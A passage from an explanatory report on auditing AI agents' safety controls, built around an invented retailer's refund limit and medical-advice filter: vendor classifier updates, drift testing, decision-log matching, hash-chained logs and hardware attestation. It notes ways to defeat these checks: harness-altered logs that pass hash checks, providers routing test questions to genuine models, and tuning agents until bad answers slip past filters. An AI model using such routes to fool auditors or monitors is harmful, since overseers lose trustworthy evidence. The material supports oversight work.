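Oracle comes closer to what an auditor needs. An Oracle version number such as 1.0.1 represents the behaviour of the protections (*Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*, 2026), whereas an AWS version number represents the customer's settings. Oracle's customers can stay on a chosen version and look up its activation date and, if one is set, its retirement date. If they don't choose a version, they get Oracle's default.

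Microsoft's practice is harder to establish. Microsoft gives models a default set of controls named Microsoft.DefaultV2, but the classifiers behind that name may change. In August 2025, a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's support forum wrote, in an answer that is not an official statement, that the Azure OpenAI filter had no public changelog and that Microsoft could adjust its classifiers without changing the version of the programming interface. Microsoft does announce some changes to related products. In February 2026, it reported that its language service now detected phone numbers more broadly, the kind of update that would matter for the retailer's data rule.

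Even official notices need checking. In October 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* announced that the company would retire old versions of the service's API from 28 January 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025.

When OpenAI released its omni-moderation classifier in September 2024, developers could request either a version with a date in its name or a "latest" label that OpenAI could move to a newer model. For an earlier moderation model, OpenAI promised developers who used its "stable" label advance notice of updates. A dated name helps only if the retailer's software requests it, so the auditor should check which name the code uses.

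### How an update makes a test out of date

An auditor who tests a filter in February and reports on January to June is assuming that the filter stayed the same throughout. The auditor can check whether the refund limit changed by comparing the rules on different dates, but only the vendor knows whether a classifier changed. If the vendor updates the classifier in April without telling anyone, the February result is for a version no longer in use, and the retailer's own records don't show the change.

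An update that improves a filter on average can still make it worse for one customer. Vendors often update filters to reduce false alarms, and a filter that blocks less may also miss more. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a customer complained to Microsoft that texts the filter used to block as "high" severity were now passing as "low", although the settings had not changed. Nobody has verified the report. The customer's first example is a Korean question about the latest IT news, so Microsoft may have corrected a mistake. An auditor would need to know about the change either way.

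The retailer can look for such changes by sending the same test texts to the filter again and again. AWS lets customers call a guardrail directly, without running the agent, which keeps changes in the model out of the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write perhaps 200 test texts. Some should clearly break the medical rule, some should clearly respect it, and many should be borderline.
2. Send each text 20 times in the first week and record how often the filter blocks it.
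3. Repeat this every week with the same guardrail version, tier and region.
4. Investigate when the results change by more than they normally vary from week to week.

The repetitions are necessary because scores can vary slightly between runs, as Jinno found with the violent Japanese sentence. Borderline texts are the most useful for detecting changes to the classifier. If the filter blocks a text in 10 of 20 runs, even a small change may move that number to 2 or 19, whereas a text asking for a lethal dose of painkillers might still be blocked in all 20 runs after many updates.

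*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* applies the same idea to language models. Its method, B3IT, searches for inputs where the model's top candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, then monitors the answers to those inputs. It needs only the words the model returns. In controlled tests, it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method with the same limited access, and it detected changes about as well as methods that use more information from the vendor.

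Such changes appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It used log probabilities, numbers some services return that show how likely each word was under the model. It found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 of the services (about 15%). Almost all involved models that anyone can download, where customers might expect the most stability. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

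The 15% figure is for language models, so it is weak evidence of how often filters change. If the monitoring results shift, the retailer knows that something changed but not what or why. The results can also stay the same when the vendor has changed how the filter treats texts unlike the 200 in the set. For example, a retailer whose tests are all in English would probably miss an update that affects only Portuguese.

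### Detecting a different model behind the same name

The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied a suspicious version of this problem, in which a provider sells access to one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. The cheaper model may be a quantized copy, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. They compared several ways for a customer to find out:

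| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing style | About 50% correct at telling quantized copies from originals, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It may name its family or developer, but questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time |
| Compare scores on standard exams | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantized copy scored 77.8% |
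| Demand identical answers | Commercial services never exactly matched a local copy of the model in 100 queries, even with randomness turned off |
| Compare log probabilities | Sensitive enough to detect quantization, but affected by differences in hardware and software |

They also tested maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical method that compares two collections of answers, one from the service and one from a genuine copy of the model. The method measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same word or word fragment. It takes the average similarity within each collection, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the collections. If both collections came from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the collections many times and recalculates, to see how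 far from zero the result could be by chance alone.

For the smaller models, this test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. It did better on larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate set for the test. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

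Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider. Log probabilities give the strongest signal, but the auditor needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, so they can't be used to check models that developers keep private. Amazon Bedrock did not return log probabilities in March 2025. Cai and colleagues regard hardware attestation, in which the processor identifies the code it ran, as the most robust solution, but it depends on the vendor's cooperation.

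Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids query patterns that a provider could recognise as a test, and reports better detection than earlier methods for the same number of queries, but the auditor still needs to run a genuine copy of the model locally. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines resellers of model access. Its method, evaluated on 16 models, also estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute model.

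The retailer's task is easier than the one Cai and colleagues took on. It only wants to know whether its filter has changed since February, so it can compare new results with earlier ones and doesn't need a genuine copy. A large cloud company that publicly announces upgrades also has little reason to hide one when the 200 test texts are run. The retailer still assumes that the vendor treats test texts like any others, and the auditor's report should state that assumption.

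### A minimum evidence file

The file below is a proposal for the retailer, meant to let an auditor who arrives in September reconstruct any day since January.

| Item | What it contains at the retailer | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-to-control table | Each clause of the policy, the control that enforces it, and any clause without one | Retailer |
| Component inventory | The eight parts of the agent, with start and end dates for each version | Retailer, with the classifier build from the vendor |
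| Change log | What changed, when, who approved it and whether anyone tested it | Retailer |
| Vendor notices | Dated copies of announcements and documentation, and written answers to questions | Vendor, saved by the retailer |
| Measured error rates | Misses and false alarms, with the test texts, correct answers, date, settings and region | Retailer or an outside tester |
| Exceptions | What the retailer exempted, why, who agreed and when the exemption ends | Retailer |
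| Retention periods | How long the retailer and the vendor each keep every kind of record | Both |

The policy-to-control table should include mismatches that the retailer accepted, such as the packaging exception that AWS's denied topics can't express. If the table omits this mismatch, an auditor may count every blocked quotation from packaging as a fault.

An error rate is nearly useless without a record of how it was measured. The filter's 10% miss rate might come from a test on English texts in the Classic tier, while the agent now serves Portuguese-speaking customers in the Standard tier. The retailer should also keep the test texts so that an auditor can rerun them after an update and compare the results.

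Retention periods have to cover the whole audit period and the months in which the auditor does the work. If the vendor deletes its record of blocked replies after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in July to examine January to June will find nothing before April. Unless the retailer has exported the records regularly, nobody can check the first three months. Chat transcripts contain personal data, so keeping everything forever is also a poor solution. Laws may set both minimum and maximum retention periods.

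### Six months with one update

In this invented example, the retailer asks an auditor to report on its agent from 1 January to 30 June. The retailer uses version 7 of its guardrail throughout and allows the medical filter to miss at most 15% of violations. On 12 February the auditor tests the filter on 400 replies that pharmacists have identified as medical advice, and it misses 40 (10%). On 14 April the vendor updates the classifier. On 5 May the auditor repeats the test with the same 400 replies, and the filter misses 72 (18%). With 400 replies, the difference is too large to be chance.

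| Conclusion | Does it survive the update? |
|---|---|
| No refund above $200 went out without approval | Yes. The auditor checked the payment ledger, and the classifier plays no part in it |
| The retailer's filter settings stayed the same | Yes. The agent used version 7 on every date |
| The filter examined every reply | Only if the auditor checks again after 14 April, because an update can change which texts a filter skips |
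| Few customers received medical advice | Yes, if pharmacists read a random sample of transcripts from all six months |
| The filter misses about 10% of violations | Only up to 13 April |
| The filter missed no more than 15% throughout the period | No |

Averaging the two results would hide the failure. Suppose the model drafts ten replies a day that contain medical advice. In the 103 days before the update, the filter misses about 103 of 1,030 such replies. In the remaining 78 days, it misses about 140 of 780. Over the whole period it misses about 243 of 1,810, or 13.4%, which is within the retailer's limit. But a claim about operating effectiveness applies throughout the period, and the filter's miss rate exceeded the limit for 78 days.

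The result for 1 January to 13 April also depends on the old classifier having stayed the same throughout, since the auditor tested it only on 12 February. The best evidence for this would be a statement from the vendor that it made no other changes. Steady weekly test results would be weaker evidence but still useful.

If the vendor had not disclosed the update, the auditor would have to rely on the retailer's own monitoring to date it. With weekly tests, the retailer might see normal results on 9 April and unusual ones on 16 April, which would place the change within that week. Without weekly tests, the auditor would know only that the filter changed sometime in the 82 days between the two audit tests, and could not tell how long it had been above the limit. An auditor who tested only in February would report a 10% miss rate for all six months, which would be wrong for 78 days even though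 all the retailer's records were in order.

Pinning would have avoided most of this. If the vendor had let customers stay on the old classifier, the retailer could have tested the new one in April, seen the 18%, and kept the old one until the vendor fixed the problem. But the retailer would also have gone without any better protection against new attacks that came in the same update. A reasonable compromise is to pin the version, test each new one within a few weeks, then switch to it and record the date.

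### What vendors could disclose without giving much away

Vendors have good reasons to keep some details private. An attacker who learns exactly what a filter detects can write an attack that avoids it. In April 2026, Google Cloud stopped naming security vendors and threat signatures in Model Armor's antivirus results, partly for security. A vendor that spent years training a classifier also doesn't want competitors to copy it. And announcing a fix for a new kind of attack two weeks before releasing it gives attackers two weeks to use that attack.

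These reasons justify withholding the classifier's internal values, its training data and the vendor's list of known weaknesses. They don't justify withholding the fact that it changed. An auditor could do most of the work described here with five modest disclosures:

- A build identifier in the record of every check. It can be an arbitrary number, which reveals nothing about how the classifier works.
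- The date and time of each change in each region.
- The filters and languages that the change affected.
- The miss rate and false-alarm rate before and after the change, on a test set that the vendor keeps private.
- A period in which customers can run the old and new builds side by side.

A control's version number and date matter most because auditors use them to decide when to test again. Google and Oracle already publish both for their filters, so other vendors can't easily argue that publishing them is too dangerous. The error rates a vendor reports for its own controls are less valuable because the vendor has a conflict of interest.

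Running two builds side by side is the most expensive item, since the vendor must keep old software running for customers who may never use it. A vendor could limit the overlap to 30 days, or offer the old build only for testing. For emergency fixes, it could skip the advance notice and tell customers within a day or two that it had changed the classifier. The auditor could not then test the old build, but would still know the date the earlier result stopped applying.

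## Evidence that a control ran on every action

A saved setting shows that the retailer turned on a $200 refund limit. To confirm that the limit applied to every refund from January to June, an auditor needs a record of each decision and a way to find refunds that have no record.

### What a decision record needs

A decision record is the log entry for one action that a control allowed or blocked. For the $240 coffee machine refund, a useful record would contain:

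- the time, the agent, and the customer it was serving
- the tool and the values it received, including the order number and the amount
- the version of the rule, and the decision
- whether the gateway enforced the decision or only recorded it
- a reference to the employee's approval, if there was one
- an identifier that also appears in the payment system

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant record, nobody can tell from the records whether the agent complied, however many events they cover. For example, an auditor cannot use a log of 10,000 refunds to check a $200 limit if the log omits the amounts.

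Such gaps appear to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so when a rule depended on earlier events, the checker could only flag risky types of action. Without times, an auditor can't tell whether an employee approved a refund before or after the agent paid it.

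The field for enforcement matters because a gateway in AWS's log-only mode records a denial but still lets the refund through. A developer's test in Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* found in December 2025, before the general release, that allowed and denied requests looked identical in the gateway's ordinary logs.

AWS says it logs every enforcement decision in CloudWatch, its monitoring service. However, some of that data is totals, and a total of 310 denials doesn't show which refunds the gateway denied. AWS says the retailer has to turn on tracing to see how the rules applied to a particular request. If tracing was off in January, an auditor who arrives in July may have only totals for January.

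### Matching refunds to decisions

Suppose that the payment system shows 10,000 refunds under the agent's account from January to June. The gateway's log contains 9,940 decisions to allow a refund and 310 to deny one. Subtracting 9,940 from 10,000 suggests that 60 refunds went unchecked. Matching the records one by one, in both directions, gives a different answer:

| Result of matching | Number | Likely explanation |
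|---|---|---|
| Refund with a decision to allow it | 9,918 | The control ran |
| Refund with a decision to deny it | 7 | The control ran, but the gateway did not enforce the result |
| Refund with no decision | 75 | The refund bypassed the gateway, or the log is incomplete |
| Decision to allow, but no refund | 22 | The payment failed afterwards |
| Decision to deny, and no refund | 303 | The control blocked the refund |

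The subtraction hid part of the gap, because the 22 decisions without a refund cancelled out 22 refunds with no decision allowing them. It also counted the seven denied refunds as unchecked, although the control had examined them. All seven were above $200 and had no approval, and they went through because an administrator had put the gateway in log-only mode for an afternoon.

The auditor then investigates the 75 refunds with no decision:

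- Employees issued 41 of them by phone, using the same account as the agent. These are outside the claim, which covers only the agent.
- The agent issued 26 through a test connection that a developer had forgotten to remove. Three of these were above $200 and had no approval.
- Eight date from an hour for which the gateway's log is missing. All were below $200.

The agent therefore issued 9,959 refunds, and the records confirm that the control ran on 9,925 of them, or 99.7%. Ten refunds broke the policy. The amounts in the payment ledger show that the eight refunds from the missing hour complied with the refund rule, but the auditor can't tell whether the control checked them.

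One-to-one matching depends on the shared identifier. Without it, the auditor has to match on order number, amount and time, which fails when a customer receives two $150 refunds on the same order. Matching also depends on a complete payment ledger. The auditor can test its completeness against the bank statements.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same approach and allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. One proven violation contradicts the claim "every refund complied", but to support it, the auditor needs records that would have revealed any violation. Zhao proves this by imagining two versions of the same month. In one, every action complied. In the other, the agent took the same actions plus one that broke the policy and left no trace. If the records are the same in both versions, the auditor cannot establish which one happened.

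This is stricter than ordinary assurance work, where auditors test samples and tolerate small errors. Zhao does not address sampling or materiality. An auditor could reasonably accept eight small refunds with no decision record, but the 26 refunds that bypassed the gateway are more serious, because the same connection could have paid out any amount.

Auditors also need to match approvals to actions. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm one email, and the mail gateway shows that it was sent. But the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email contradicts the firm's claim. At the retailer, the auditor should look for approvals in the system where employees log in, and check that each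 one names the order and the amount, so that an approval for $210 isn't accepted for a refund of $2,100.

For the medical filter, the auditor checks that each reply a customer received has a result from the filter. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* lists what the service can return with each check, including separate results for denied topics, harmful content and personal data. These fields are optional, so the auditor should ask AWS whether a missing result for denied topics means that the filter found nothing or that it didn't run.

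The retailer's software probably saves both the replies and the filter's results. If it crashes and saves neither, the two sets of records will still match. A count from another source, such as the service that delivers the chat messages or the vendor's bill for checks, would reveal the missing records.

### What tamper-evident logs add

The matching is reliable only if the records are accurate, and someone could edit the records to hide ten bad refunds. A tamper-evident log makes such edits visible. It uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from data and that changes completely if even one character of the data changes. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits a March entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

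*aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a permission system for agents in which each log row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking program recalculates the chain of hashes from the beginning and reports the first break. The hashes cover a fingerprint of the customer's data rather than the data itself, so the retailer can erase the data after the retention period and still show that the gateway made a decision.

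AWS does something similar for its CloudTrail logs. Every hour it produces a digest file with the hashes of the log files it delivered in that hour and the signature of the previous digest, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. An auditor can use these to find out whether anyone changed or deleted a log file after delivery. Tamper-evident records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action in advance and making a tamper-evident record of it.

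The protection depends on who controls the log. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its system detected all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries in a chained log. But the log's hashes depend on a secret key, and the test assumed that the attacker did not have it. A retailer that holds the key to its own log could rewrite the whole chain. *aiAuthZ* addresses this by letting the operator store the latest hash in an outside system that nobody can edit. If the retailer sends that hash to its auditor every night, it can't rewrite March's entries in July without the auditor noticing.

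A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after it was written, but not an entry that was false or missing from the start. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one coding-agent harness, then made the harness omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it.

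Logs can also be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls, either for this reason or for one other. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

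Reading logs more carefully doesn't reliably reveal alterations. In one test, researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs. The AI reader that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

Keeping a second record outside the harness did work. The researchers logged all traffic with the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed, then compared this record with the harness's log in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls also matched the second record, which is evidence that the operator had not edited that record. The reason for keeping a second record also applies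 to customer service, but the detection rates may not, because the tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes.

The retailer already has several such records. The gateway's log comes from AWS, and the payment ledger may come from a separate payment company. The agent's developers control neither. However, the retailer buys its model, platform and filters from one vendor, so three records that agree may all come from the same company. Their agreement is good evidence that the retailer made no mistake, but much weaker evidence that the vendor made none. For refunds, the payment company provides a check on both. The medical filter has no such independent check, because only the vendor can see which classifier examined a reply.

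### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation offers a way to check what ran on someone else's computer. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's operator cannot look into or alter. The process has five steps:

1. The developer publishes the code of a program, *f*.
2. The platform loads *f* into the protected area and calculates a hash of it, *m*, known as the measurement.
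3. The program receives an input *x*, produces a response *r*, and calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The platform puts *m* and *d* into a document and signs it with a key that the operator cannot reach.
5. A verifier checks the signature against the platform's public certificate, calculates the expected measurement from the published code, and hashes its own copies of *x* and *r*. Everything has to match.

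If the measurement matches the expected code, the verifier knows that this exact code produced this response to this input. The verifier still has to read the code or rely on someone who has, because the platform would also sign for a filter that approves everything. The verifier also has to trust the company behind the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack the hardware's protected areas, but verifiers can use the measurement to reject versions with known weaknesses.

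### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies this method to safety filters. The threat is a developer who advertises a well-known open-source filter but skips, misconfigures or secretly changes it. Users can't inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret.

The system puts the filter in a public wrapper program. The platform measures the wrapper before the developer's private agent loads, so the agent's instructions stay secret. Inside the protected area, the agent can reach a model only through the wrapper, which applies the filter to inputs, tool calls and outputs. The implementation uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of a protected area.

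The researchers simulated three kinds of cheating. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials where the developer had changed a line of the filter's code, all 100 where someone had changed a byte of the signed document, and all 100 where the user received an altered response. Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so these results mainly confirm that the researchers built the system correctly. The results don't measure how well the system would withstand an attack on the protected area.

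The delays were noticeable but tolerable for a chat:

| Task | Ordinary set-up | With the proof system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response, content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact-checking filter | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's response, fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The computer cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run the same agent. That comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, a difference that would hardly matter to a retailer that issues 10,000 refunds in six months.

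The quality of the filter is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3, the Meta classifier used as the content filter, missed 46% of unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. Each missed item could have come with a valid proof that the filter had examined it. The researchers say nobody should advertise the proof as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can test the agent against an open-source filter until its bad answers get through.

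The demonstration also does not cover every action. Users of a Telegram bot could ask for a proof, or the agent could offer one when a question seemed important, so some replies may have no proof. A valid proof for one reply is not evidence about the next. For an audit, the software would have to produce a proof for every reply, and the auditor would have to match the proofs to the replies that customers received, as with refunds.

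The demonstration also signed only the response, not the user's question, although the full design can sign both. This would be a serious omission for medical advice, because "Yes, that is safe to take" could be a harmless answer about a vitamin or a dangerous one about mixing painkillers with alcohol.

### When the classifier runs somewhere else

The experiment was also limited because Llama Guard ran outside the protected area. The wrapper sent each text to it through OpenRouter, an outside service that provides access to many models. The proof therefore covers the code that called Llama Guard and handled its answer, but not Llama Guard itself. The same limitation affects anyone who rents a filter. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the verifier must decide whether to trust that service.

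The retailer would be in the same position with AWS's medical filter. It could prove that its software sent every reply to version 7 of its guardrail and withheld each reply that the service marked for blocking. That proof would be useful because it would show that no developer had switched off the check. But if AWS updated the classifier on 14 April, the retailer's proofs would look the same before and after the update.

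To close the gap, the vendor would have to run the classifier in a protected area too and sign a statement for every check. It would need five items:

| Signed item | What an auditor could confirm |
|---|---|
| Hash of the classifier's code and internal values | The filter was the build that the auditor tested |
| Hash of the thresholds and the retailer's settings | The vendor applied the right strictness and definition |
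| Hash of the text, plus a random number from the retailer | The result belongs to this reply and is not a copy of an old one |
| The decision | The retailer's software obeyed it |
| A running number for the retailer's checks | No statements are missing from the series |

The vendor could keep the classifier secret, because a hash identifies a file without revealing its contents. But then the auditor couldn't calculate the expected hash from published code. The vendor would have to let the auditor test the classifier in a protected area that reports the same hash, so the auditor knows which build they tested.

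The strength of this evidence also depends on who signs it. If AWS ran its filter on Nitro Enclaves, AWS would be signing evidence about its own filter. The signature would still reveal honest mistakes, such as an old build left running in one region, but it would be weak evidence that AWS itself was not cheating. A signature that relies on a chip from another company, such as Intel or AMD, would be more independent.

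### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, offer a partial model for this. They address a stand-off in which a company won't show its model to the auditor and the auditor won't show its test questions to the company, in case the company trains the model on them. Their solution has three stages:

1. If necessary, the protected area makes a smaller copy of the model and signs a statement linking the copy to the original.
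2. The company and the auditor each send their material in encrypted form. The protected area runs the test, then signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The signed result goes into a public log.
3. When a customer uses the model, the protected area checks that its hash matches the one in the log. It then signs a statement that links the model, the customer's prompt, the response and the test score.

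The prototype ran Llama 3.1, in its version with eight billion internal values, on Nitro Enclaves. Because memory was limited, the researchers used a compressed copy. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor:

| Measure | Protected area | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a broad knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
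| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At that speed, a 200-token reply would take almost two minutes, which is acceptable for an overnight test but too slow for a customer chat. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their own prices imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the same kind of ordinary processor without the protected area. They expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support protected areas, though at the time several of these could not work together to run the largest models.

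The first two stages certify that a particular model got a particular score on particular questions, and they prevent the company from swapping in a better model just for the test. But a certificate from February doesn't show which model answered a customer in May, or whether the retailer's software sent the reply to the filter. Brown similarly notes that the method certifies that a benchmark ran, but not how reliably the system behaves across the situations it encounters in use.

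The third stage does cover production, because it ties each response to the model that the auditor tested. If the same method had been applied to the retailer's filter, the hash in the signed statements would have changed with the update on 14 April, and the auditor would have known that the February result no longer applied. The method would still miss any reply that never reached the filter, so the auditor would also have to compare the number of signed statements with the number of replies customers received.

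## Testing whether a control works

Logs and signatures can show that the medical filter examined a reply, but not whether it made the right decision. To test that, an auditor has to send it texts for which pharmacists have already agreed on the correct decision. The vendor doesn't have to help, because AWS lets customers call a guardrail directly.

### What an auditor can measure from outside

The test needs texts that break the medical rule, to measure the filter's miss rate, and texts that follow it, to measure the false-alarm rate (the share of permitted texts that the filter blocks). The most useful permitted texts closely resemble forbidden ones. For example, the auditor might pair a reply that repeats the dose printed on a box of paracetamol with one that recommends two extra tablets.

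A filter can achieve a low miss rate by blocking nearly everything, so the auditor also needs its false-alarm rate. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general-purpose language models used as filters. None of the three researchers sells filters. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of harmful requests disguised to get past a filter, more than any other system, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in similar disguises. The retailer's customers rarely write that way, so the product's false-alarm rate in a shop chat would probably be much lower.

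Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones when violations are rare. Suppose the retailer's model drafts 1,000 replies a day and ten of them contain medical advice. A filter with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate correctly blocks nine replies and wrongly blocks about 50. The retailer will soon want to loosen the filter, and if it does, the miss rate the auditor measured will no longer apply.

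The auditor can also word the same question ten ways and count how often the control's decision changes. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of filters for text, images and sound, found that many react too strongly to superficial wording. Their scores for resisting this ranged from 11.7 to 95.7, with higher being better.

A control needs a separate test in each language. When Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data, the median general-purpose model caught 80% of them. For seven of the eight other groups of disguises, the median was between 86% and 96%. Portuguese is not one of the languages with little training data, so the retailer can't infer its own result from the 80% figure.

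Finally, the auditor should test what happens when the filter doesn't respond. In a copy of the agent, the auditor can cut the connection to the filter, or delay its response until the software times out, and check whether the agent's reply still reaches the customer. This tests the retailer's software and requires nothing from the vendor.

A filter's results can change considerably depending on how software handles texts that get no verdict. In one of the *BELLS-O* datasets, OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b gave a verdict on only 117 of 199 attacks and caught 79 of those, or 67.5%. Waibl and colleagues left the other 82 out of the rate. If a company's software let texts without a verdict through, it would stop only 40% of the attacks. If it blocked them, it would stop 81%, but it would also block harmless texts that got no verdict.

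### How commercial filters did in independent tests

The broadest published comparison that includes the filters from AWS and Microsoft is probably the one by Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance, law and education, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote texts that broke each rule, along with similar texts that respected it, for a total of more than 100,000. The researchers ran 19 filters on them. These miss rates follow from the shares of forbidden texts that the two cloud filters caught:

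| Rules tested | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails missed | Azure Content Safety missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 20.3% | 98.2% |
| Finance | 47.0% | 100.0% |
| Online communities | 50.1% | 89.3% |
| EU data protection law | 64.4% | 99.7% |
| EU AI Act | 72.9% | 98.7% |

Microsoft designed its filter's standard categories to catch hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, not insider trading, so these figures don't mean that the filter is useless. But a bank could turn it on, tell its auditor that the agent "has content safety controls", and still have almost no protection against breaches of its finance rules. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. Both vendors may have updated their filters since 2025.

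*BELLS-O* reports better results for filters in general. The best systems caught 93% to 96% of harmful texts, often with false-alarm rates below 1%. However, Waibl and colleagues used only clearly harmful and clearly harmless texts in this part of the test. The retailer's difficult cases are borderline, such as a customer asking whether an antihistamine is "fine with a glass of wine".

### What a clean test proves

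Suppose the auditor sends the medical filter 300 replies that contain medical advice, and it blocks them all. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest p that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result, which is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in 100,000 comparable actions |
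|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 9,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The bound is the highest rate that the tests can't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

Which actions count as comparable depends on the test. The 300 texts all contained medical advice, so the bound applies to drafts that contain it. With 1,810 such drafts in six months, a 1% miss rate would let about 18 through. If the auditor instead read 300 randomly chosen conversations and found no medical advice, the bound would apply to all conversations, and up to about 990 in every 100,000 could contain some. If an audit report gives only "300 tests, no failures" without explaining what the auditor tested, readers can't tell which bound applies.

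Most real tests find some failures, and the auditor then calculates a range for the true failure rate. In the invented January-to-June example, the filter missed 40 of 400 texts in February, or 10%. The 95% range for its miss rate is about 7% to 13%, which is below the retailer's limit of 15%. If the auditor had used 50 texts and the filter had missed five, the rate would still be 10%, but the range would be about 4% to 21%. That range extends above the limit, so the test would not support the claim.

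The auditor should choose the number of tests and the pass mark in advance. To support a failure rate of at most 1%, the filter has to pass 299 tests without a failure, or 473 with at most one. An auditor who sees one failure in the first 299 can't drop that text and continue. If the vendor fixes the failure, the auditor needs new texts for the next test, because the fix may work only on the texts the vendor saw.

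### When the bound is wrong

The formula assumes independent tests, and rewordings of the same question are not independent. One dataset in *BELLS-O* contains 9,069 prompts, all derived from 11 basic requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate its design effect at about 53, so 5,300 of these prompts give an estimate about as precise as 100 independent ones would. The retailer's auditor could easily overcount its tests by writing 30 questions, rewording each ten times and reporting 300 tests. In the worst case, the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

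It also assumes that the test texts resemble what the filter will encounter in use. Two tests of Qwen3Guard, a filter that anyone can download, show how much this matters. In *BELLS-O*, its eight-billion-parameter version missed 5% of plainly harmful requests. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) found that a version of the same size missed 46% on average across 13 datasets. Many of those datasets contained prompt attacks, and the filter's settings may also have differed. Results for Google's ShieldGemma filters varied even more. Kang and colleagues found that they missed at least 48% of forbidden texts in every field. In *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 filters, the same family had far more false alarms than misses. A buyer who read only one of these two studies would conclude that ShieldGemma was too lax or too strict, depending on the study.

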